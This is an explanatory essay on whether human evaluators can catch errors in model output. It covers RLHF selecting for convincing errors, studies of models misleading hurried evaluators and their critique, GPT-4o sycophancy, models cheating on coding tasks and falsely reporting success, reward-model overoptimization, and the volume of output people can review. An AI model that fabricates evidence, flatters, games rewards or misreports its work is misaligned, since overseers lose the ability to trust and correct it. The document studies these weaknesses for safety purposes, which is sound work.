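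An alignment researcher at Anthropic reported from direct experience that the company still depended extensively on human oversight and review to find alignment problems. The researcher hoped that each model could eventually help align its successor with much less human checking, but thought developers had not yet reached that point.

These positions are largely compatible, since human review can be too limited to guarantee that a model is safe and still find problems that nothing else has found. They differ mainly on how soon models can take over the checking. Barak's optimism depends on models staying honest enough to do it. He warns that if models began to scheme, developers would struggle even to measure their alignment, because models already know so much about their situation.

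## Does training on human approval produce errors that people miss?

Training on human approval can lower the share of errors that evaluators catch, even if they stay as skilled and attentive as before. In RLHF, an error they notice lowers the model's reward, but an answer with an error they miss gets as much reward as a correct one, or more if it reads better. Training therefore removes the noticeable errors first, and those that remain are increasingly the kind evaluators tend to miss.

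In the earlier arithmetic on repeated filtering, errors that nobody recognized spread slowly because evaluators wrongly rejected some good outputs. They spread faster if evaluators prefer them. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct but full of caveats, 30% contain obvious errors and 10% contain convincing errors. Evaluators approve 70% of the correct answers, 20% of those with obvious errors and 90% of those with convincing errors, and each new model copies the approved answers exactly.

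| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Obvious errors | Convincing errors | Answers approved | Bad answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 57% | 63% |
| 2 | 76% | 3% | 21% | 73% | 19% |
| 5 | 63% | 0.1% | 37% | 77% | 10% |
| 10 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 83% | 10% |

The share of correct answers peaks after two rounds, and after ten rounds two thirds of the answers are wrong. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only approval would miss the decline.

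The catch rate falls if evaluators notice some errors more easily than others, but convincing errors take over only if evaluators also approve them more often than correct answers. If the evaluators in this example approved 95% of correct answers, convincing errors would become less common in the long run, falling to about 9% of answers after ten rounds, though evaluators would still catch only a tenth of those errors.

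### When a flaw spreads

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a general condition for RLHF to make a flaw more common. In the notation used earlier, r is an answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, so a smaller β means stronger training. If a share p of the original model's answers to a prompt have the flaw, ideal training changes that share by:

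p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)/m

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among answers with the flaw, m₀ is the average among answers without it, and m is the average over all answers. The flaw spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀. If the original model never produces the flaw, p is zero, so training has nothing to amplify. When training is strong, a few flawed answers with extremely high rewards can spread the flaw, even if flawed answers score lower on average.

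The team tested this on sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a false belief the user has expressed. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Keeping only the highest-scoring of several answers from a model increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

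Selecting for approval therefore pushed the model toward the truth on most prompts but away from it on a large minority. But the scores came from reward models, so some of the bias may come from how those models learned from people's preferences.

Shapira and colleagues also calculated the smallest penalty that would stop sycophancy from growing on a given prompt. Whenever m₁ is larger than m₀, developers would subtract β ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. Developers also can't penalize flaws that nobody has recognized.

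### An experiment with hurried evaluators

If a model learns to exploit a weakness in the reward model that people don't share, it may produce text that any evaluator can see is bad, and people can reject it in the next round. A weakness that the reward model has learned from its evaluators is harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training against an imperfect reward would also mislead people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

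The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests in the problem's official set. In a pilot study, evaluators had relied on a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. This crude reward correlated more strongly with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

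People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The answers to the questions went to 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, who could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students experienced in Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The catch rates in the table are calculated from how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs.

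| Task | Rise in approval after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59% → 35% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53% → 30% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70% → 52% |

The models' outputs were barely more correct after training, but people approved more of them. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

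Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so the result wasn't driven by a few gullible people.

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead. Accuracy improved, and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less than those of the models trained on the imperfect rewards. The imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seem to have caused the more convincing errors.

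The kinds of errors also changed. Before RLHF, the question-answering model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one argument, the model made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

Before RLHF, the model's faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards they could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. They were also harder to read and contained fewer of the faults that evaluators looked for first, such as code that reads past the end of a list. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its layout was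 so clear that evaluators could easily find the fault.

The team also tried to find the errors with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector did little better than guessing, although a similar one had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, accept that optimizing for human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, but dispute that the original experiment shows this happening in a standard RLHF process. They read the code and found that, in the question-answering task, the reward model's input didn't include the story. The model scored an argument using only the question and the possible answers, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but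 couldn't check them against the story.

The model being trained also saw too little of the story. The code cut a typical passage to about a tenth of its length, and in about 86–88% of cases GPT-4o judged that the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A model that can't work out the answer can still earn more reward by improving its argument.

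The programming task had a milder version of the same issue. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard for evaluators to read.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both the reward model and the model in training, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

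Chandna and colleagues attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but one of their own tests contradicts this. They shortened the stories again while keeping the newer model and the revised prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model did need the full story to improve. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, so the change of model or prompts must have removed that pattern. They did not test which change was responsible.

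They also did not repeat the human study, so the rerun can't show whether people would have caught more of the model's errors. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have learned to make its remaining errors more convincing.

In a written reply, the original team said that the reward model's flaws were part of the design, meant to simulate evaluators who lack the time to check a long article. They said they had not instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They added that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that companies with less computing power than the largest developers might still have this problem.

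The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. Evaluators often judge an argument without checking it, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have done. But the evaluators in this experiment had the passage and three minutes to consult it, while the reward model had nothing to check the argument against. Cutting the input to the model in training only stops that model from finding the right answer and doesn't simulate a human weakness.

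The critique doesn't invalidate the measurements of people's judgement. Evaluators did accept more wrong answers after the model was trained, even with the passage in front of them. But the critique undermines the claim that standard RLHF caused this, and therefore any estimate of how large the effect usually is. The programming result is more secure because most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if cuts to the rest explained most of the effect.

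The faulty setup may still resemble some real training. When a question is at the limit of a model's abilities, the model may fail to find the right answer and an evaluator may be unable to check it. More training on approval could then improve the model's argument without changing its answer.

Some separate evidence suggests that approval and misleading language can rise together. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, evasive wording ("weasel words") increased by about 10%, and unverified claims by about 4%. These figures don't show how many of the misleading responses a careful evaluator would have caught.

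### User ratings and GPT-4o

A related problem occurred in a released product, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

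The small user trial before release was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether people liked the answers. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The update reached all users on 25 April, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The episode is weaker evidence that training produces errors people can't see, since some expert testers had sensed a problem before release and the company recognized it soon after. But a flaw that is obvious across many answers can be easy to miss in one. A single encouraging reply may look like ordinary politeness, and only a reader who has seen hundreds of conversations may notice that the model encourages everything. Evaluators who label answers one at a time would have trouble noticing this pattern.

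User ratings also differ from the labels of paid evaluators. Users judge answers to their own questions, usually without instructions, and may care more about feeling supported than about accuracy. Paid evaluators typically judge answers to other people's questions and follow guidelines about what to reward. Chandna and colleagues stress this difference. They accept that optimizing for user feedback has produced misleading models in practice, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows much about training on evaluators' labels.

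Shapira and colleagues suggest that user ratings might be worse because someone who includes a false belief in a question is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they have not tested this.

Separate evaluators would probably reduce the bias but not remove it. Some will share a common misconception with the user, and others may choose the more supportive answer even when they don't share it. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and others, who found that answers matching a user's beliefs were more likely to win comparisons, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness. OpenAI doesn't say in its account how much of its main reward signal came from paid evaluators, so we can't tell from the GPT-4o case how well those evaluators avoid rewarding sycophancy.

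### What persuasion experiments add

Recent models can be very persuasive when people instruct them to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. On British policy questions, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing.

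Participants were poor at recognizing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

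These results don't show how often evaluators catch errors. The participants were giving their opinions on policies, not checking outputs for errors, and the researchers had prompted the AI to persuade them. The study also doesn't show that RLHF makes models more persuasive. It does suggest that RLHF might reward answers packed with claims, whether or not the claims are true, if evaluators respond as the participants did.

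The effect on opinions mostly wore off. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would be little help in training, because a preference label records what the evaluator thought at the time. If the evaluator later has doubts, the label stays the same unless somebody corrects it.

### When models do safety research

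Missed errors matter more when the outputs are research on whether an AI system is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents gradually take over this research and people use the results to decide whether to release the next, more capable model. The researchers argue that people could approve a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment even if no agent deliberately sabotaged the work.

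Part of their argument is the selection effect described above, in which training on human feedback makes research look correct to reviewers. On questions where human judgement is systematically flawed, the surviving errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. This argument is convincing for agents whose reward depends on reviewers' approval. Agents that train mainly on tasks a program can check would be under less pressure to please human readers, although they could learn to exploit gaps in the program's checks.

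The evidence from current models is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The developers detected these failures, so although the figures show that models produce bad outputs, they don't show that reviewers would miss them. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

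They also expect agents to make mistakes that human researchers wouldn't make, and that reviewers therefore don't look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. This example is hypothetical, and reviewers might instead notice an unfamiliar mistake because it is strange. Once someone has found it, reviewers can add it to their checks. But Wen and colleagues' experiment with programming evaluators shows why relying on familiar warning signs is risky, since the trained model's faulty programs contained fewer of them.

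Shared errors cause a different problem when people combine many results. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a model. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Now suppose all ten studies depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that they all miss the flaw if it is. Each study can still have a 30% chance of missing the flaw, but the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%.

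Agents with the same weights and training data may well share the same assumptions, and their human reviewers may share them too. When an error repeats in ordinary training, an evaluator only has to recognize it once for developers to be able to look for it everywhere. That doesn't help if no evaluator can recognize it.

Bowkis and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, and they accept that human research also contains undetected errors, so it is unclear how much worse AI research would be. Their case is strongest for errors that people can't safely discover later. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update after real conversations exposed the problem. But if a mistaken safety assessment leads to the release of a dangerous model, the harm may come before anyone finds the mistake. Reviewers would have to find the mistake before release, using research that had already convinced them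 the model was safe.

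## How much of a model's output can people read?

The errors discussed so far got past evaluators who had read the output. Evaluators also can't catch errors in output they haven't read, so the amount they can read limits how many errors they can catch. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, someone who reads for eight hours a day without a break gets through about 114,000 words a day, or 29 million in a working year of 250 days.

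That leaves no time to judge the outputs. Evaluators also have to look up facts, run programs and compare answers, so the number of outputs they can handle depends on the task. The table uses times from the experiments described earlier and assumes that reviewing a research paper takes three full days. The last column assumes pay of £13 an hour, which is what Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers typically earned. That rate is far too low for the experts in the last row.

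| Task | Time per judgement | Judgements per person per year | Cost per judgement at £13 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two short answers | 3 minutes | 40,000 | £0.65 |
| Judging a program | 10 minutes | 12,000 | £2.17 |
| Researching a specialist question | 20 minutes | 6,000 | £4.33 |
| Reviewing a research paper | 24 hours | 83 | £312 |

### Outputs in training

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that an unfinished version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, generated about 600,000 examples of reasoning for use in fine-tuning. Assuming each example ran to 4,000 words, one person would need 84 years to read them all. A team of 40, about the number of contractors OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, would need about two years.

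Those were only the examples that DeepSeek kept. Reinforcement learning produces far more text, because the model attempts each question many times and most attempts serve only to show the training algorithm which ones scored better. Researchers call each complete attempt a rollout. Suppose a run uses 32 questions at each step, samples 16 rollouts per question and continues for 10,000 steps:

32 × 16 × 10,000 = 5.12 million rollouts

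Five million outputs of 4,000 words each contain about 20 billion words, which would take one person about 717 years to read. At £13 an hour, the wages would be about £19 million.

A large developer could probably afford that, but it would have more trouble with the schedule. Finishing the reading within a four-week run would take about 9,000 full-time readers, and each batch of judgements would have to arrive in time for the next training step. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to get labels back within half an hour, even with much shorter texts. The readers would also have to understand what they were reading. If the questions required experts at £100 an hour, the bill would rise to about £143 million, assuming enough experts existed and wanted the work.

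Evaluators could save most of this time by reading only the final answers. If the answer takes up 200 of the 4,000 words, the reading time falls from 717 years to 36, which a team of 40 could finish in less than a year. But they would miss faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, the kind of error that led Lightman and colleagues to collect labels for each step.

DeepSeek used programs to judge the millions of attempts R1 made in the reasoning-focused stage of its training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that the rewards came from fixed rules, such as whether the final answer matched a known solution or whether the code worked. People filtered and corrected model-written reasoning earlier, in the small set of examples that started the process and influenced everything after it.

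### Outputs to users

A released model also writes text for its users, and there is much more of it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each received only one 200-word answer a week, which is surely too low an estimate, that would still be 100 billion words a week, enough to occupy about 175,000 full-time readers. A team of 40 would read about one answer in 4,400.

During training, a bad answer that nobody reads can shape the next model if a faulty reward marks it as good. Once a model is in use, such an answer can mislead the person who asked, but it affects the next model only if the developer feeds it back into training, as OpenAI did indirectly when it rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings. A developer therefore doesn't need to read everything users see to protect the next model. Protecting the users is a much bigger job, and reading their conversations would also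 intrude on their privacy.

In a chat, the user reads almost every answer. That is less true of agents, which may write thousands of lines of code or fill in hundreds of forms before anyone looks at the result.

### When one output takes days to check

As models take on longer tasks, word counts understate the work of checking their output. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians. Although there were only ten attempts to check, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of the ten were likely correct. Experts had judged one attempt incorrect that OpenAI had been confident in, and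 they were still reviewing several others.

A longer proof followed in October 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe fundamental forces, in 1,147 pages. At an assumed 400 words a page, an ordinary reader could read the proof in about four working days, but reading it through would not amount to checking it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

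Raising wages can't quickly enlarge a group like that. Another result announced the same day is a claimed disproof of a well-known hypothesis about how fast algorithms can be. Its reviewers include two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. They are unpaid, and they stressed that their involvement does not certify the result, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. A developer can train thousands of people to compare chatbot answers, but only a handful may be able to judge a proof like this one, and they have their own research to do.

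A model can produce a proof faster than people can follow it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalize and verify the solution. Seven weeks after the solution's release, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument. People had work to do even on the computer-checked version, because a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that it did not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper.

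### A company that doubled its output

Software companies keep unusually good records of what happens when reviewers have more to read. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before somebody merges it into the shared code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. The company's technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI.

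Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The whole increase can't be attributed to AI use, because developers chose when to adopt the tools, and the main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold rise. Whatever the cause, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the total grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

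The next table shows how people's reviewing changed. The last two columns convert He and colleagues' rounded percentages into counts, starting from 100 pull requests and applying the 3.1-fold growth, assuming the percentages changed over the same period as the number of pull requests.

| Human review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
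| Approval without comment | 50% | 50% | 50 | 155 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found no problems, or may not have read it at all, and the records don't show which.

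Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. The company also deliberately moved reviewing to software. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically.

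Human reviewers in open-source projects also show signs of strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of pull request. In popular repositories, about 61% of the pull requests that AI agents wrote had no recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written jointly by people and AI had no outside review or comment. Both figures may overstate how many pull requests went unread, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record.

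### Why flat revert rates prove little

At He and colleagues' company, less human review doesn't seem to have let in much more bad code, which developers would probably have had to undo. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

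The merge rate is the weakest of these measures because it depends on the review process, which had itself changed, and it would be high if reviewers approved everything. Reverts are more informative because they happen later, when the code is running and its faults have had time to appear. The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden, large increase in obviously broken software. It also suggests that the reviews people stopped doing had not been preventing many such failures, or that the automated reviewers caught them instead.

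But developers can revert only the faults they notice:

revert rate = share of changes with a serious fault × share of those faults that somebody finds and undoes

Suppose 2% of changes have a serious fault and developers find and undo half of the faulty ones, so the revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 4% but developers find and undo only a quarter of them, the rate is still 1%. This is plausible when people read less of the code, because they then know less about how it should behave. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. According to He and colleagues, the revert rate also leaves out some defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

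The number of faults can also grow while the fault rate stays constant. If 2% of changes were faulty throughout, 3.1 times as many changes would bring 3.1 times as many faults. Reverts per developer did increase, by a factor of 1.4, but the number of pull requests grew faster, so the revert rate didn't rise. The results therefore don't show whether the company lost anything by reading less. They also come from a single company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, and serious design problems might not have appeared in the months He and colleagues observed.

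### Seven hundred mathematics papers at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant enough.

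If an expert could check each manuscript in a week, one person would need more than 14 years to check the whole set, and 100 people would need about seven weeks. But major results often take months or years to review. At three months each, the set would take about 180 years of expert work. Each manuscript would also need a reviewer from the right specialty.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof and one only to update a citation. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit uncovered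 the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This figure is a poor guide to how many of the 722 contain mistakes, because it includes only problems found within a day or so. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, is mainly concerned about the rest. He expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

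Some manuscripts are also so badly written that experts may never finish reading them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), another mathematician said a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

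This is a sensible way for busy people to ration their time, but it means rejecting papers for being hard to read, and a badly written proof can still be correct. If mathematicians discard many sound results this way, their false-alarm rate rises, while a clear, confidently written proof with a subtle mistake is more likely to get through. A developer who trained a model on those verdicts would reward presentation, with the risks that Wen and colleagues' experiment illustrated.

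### Does anyone need to read everything?

People can't read everything that models write, and the gap will widen as models write more and take on longer tasks. Human filtering could still work, because evaluators may not need to see every output. They can read a sample, or train a reward model on their judgements and use it to score the rest.

Whether that is enough depends partly on how often an error repeats. If a model flatters its users in one answer out of ten, a person who reads 50 random answers will almost certainly see an example, and developers can then look for the same fault elsewhere. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts occurred in only one argument, so a reader who picked 50 of the 722 manuscripts at random would have had about a 7% chance of opening the one that contained it, and would still have had to notice it.

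## Can a small set of human labels stand in for reading everything?

People can't read every output, so developers usually train a reward model on evaluators' comparisons of a small share of them. The reward model can then score any number of unread outputs. Its scores are useful only while they agree with the judgments evaluators would have made, including on new kinds of output that appear as the model being trained changes.

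### Learning from one comparison

A reward model gives each output a score, r. For every comparison an evaluator has made, training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the difference between the scores into the reward model's estimate of the probability that an evaluator makes that choice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this loss in training a model to summarize Reddit posts, and Ouyang and colleagues used it for InstructGPT.

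Suppose a reward model scores summary A at 2 and summary B at 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that an evaluator will prefer A. If the evaluator prefers A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the evaluator prefers B, the loss is −ln(0.27), or 1.31, and training pushes the scores the other way about 2.7 times as hard.

A reward model's scores are only relative, like the preferences it learns from, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same losses as scores of 2 and 1.

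Evaluators produce more comparisons from the same amount of reading when they rank several outputs at once. InstructGPT's evaluators ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, so 33,000 prompts yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. These are less useful than the same number of separate judgements, because one evaluator's opinion of one output affects many pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

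### How far the labels stretched

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare video clips one or two seconds long, so each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

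Language tasks took more human work. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had about one human judgement for every 33 training episodes. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours. They trained their summarizer for 1 million episodes, or about one comparison for every 15 episodes. Comparable figures for today's commercial models are hard to find.

At 15 episodes per comparison, the 5.12 million rollouts in the earlier example would need about 330,000 comparisons. If each output ran to 4,000 words, one person would take about 93 years to read both outputs in every pair, compared with 717 years to read everything. But the ratio of episodes to comparisons doesn't have to stay the same. Once a reward model has learned from 60,000 comparisons, it can score a billion outputs as easily as a million, so the method is limited by how reliable the scores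 remain.

Reward models predicted human judgments well on ordinary outputs. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was trained only on Reddit posts, yet it agreed with evaluators about summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, almost as often as evaluators agreed with each other (66.9%). However, it was biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

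Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. A majority vote of three evaluators matched the researchers' judgement 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single evaluator, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. Leaving out the less reliable evaluators didn't improve the reward model.

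### What happens under pressure

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs can be misleading, because training pushes a model toward whatever outputs the reward model scores highly, including ones it overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A model trained against it can raise its score more by apologizing than by answering better.

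Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training summarizers to different degrees against an early version of their reward model and asking people to judge the results. People liked the summaries more after light training. Heavier training led to what researchers call overoptimization, where people liked the summaries less even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

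Measuring overoptimization in detail would take an enormous number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized a language model against the smaller ones, and then checked the gold score. They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training.

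Let d be the square root of K, the measure of how far a model's writing has moved from the original. For best-of-n, K is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, R, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF. Roughly, α describes how much true quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce that improvement. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

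In an invented example of best-of-n with α at 1 and β at 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the reward model chooses from about 1,400 answers, and falls when it chooses from more. Halving β would double the peak score and let the reward model choose from far more answers before the score fell.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of mistake. If the reward model's score were true quality plus random noise, some of the apparent improvement would be luck, but true quality would still rise with the score. For true quality to fall, the reward model must make a more serious error, such as relying on a pattern that held in the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, if longer answers were always better among the labeled examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

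Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the language model could train against them for longer and reach a higher peak gold score. More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

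A larger language model didn't exploit the reward model more. One with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. This is mildly reassuring about whether labels can keep up with better models, but both models were small by current standards. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

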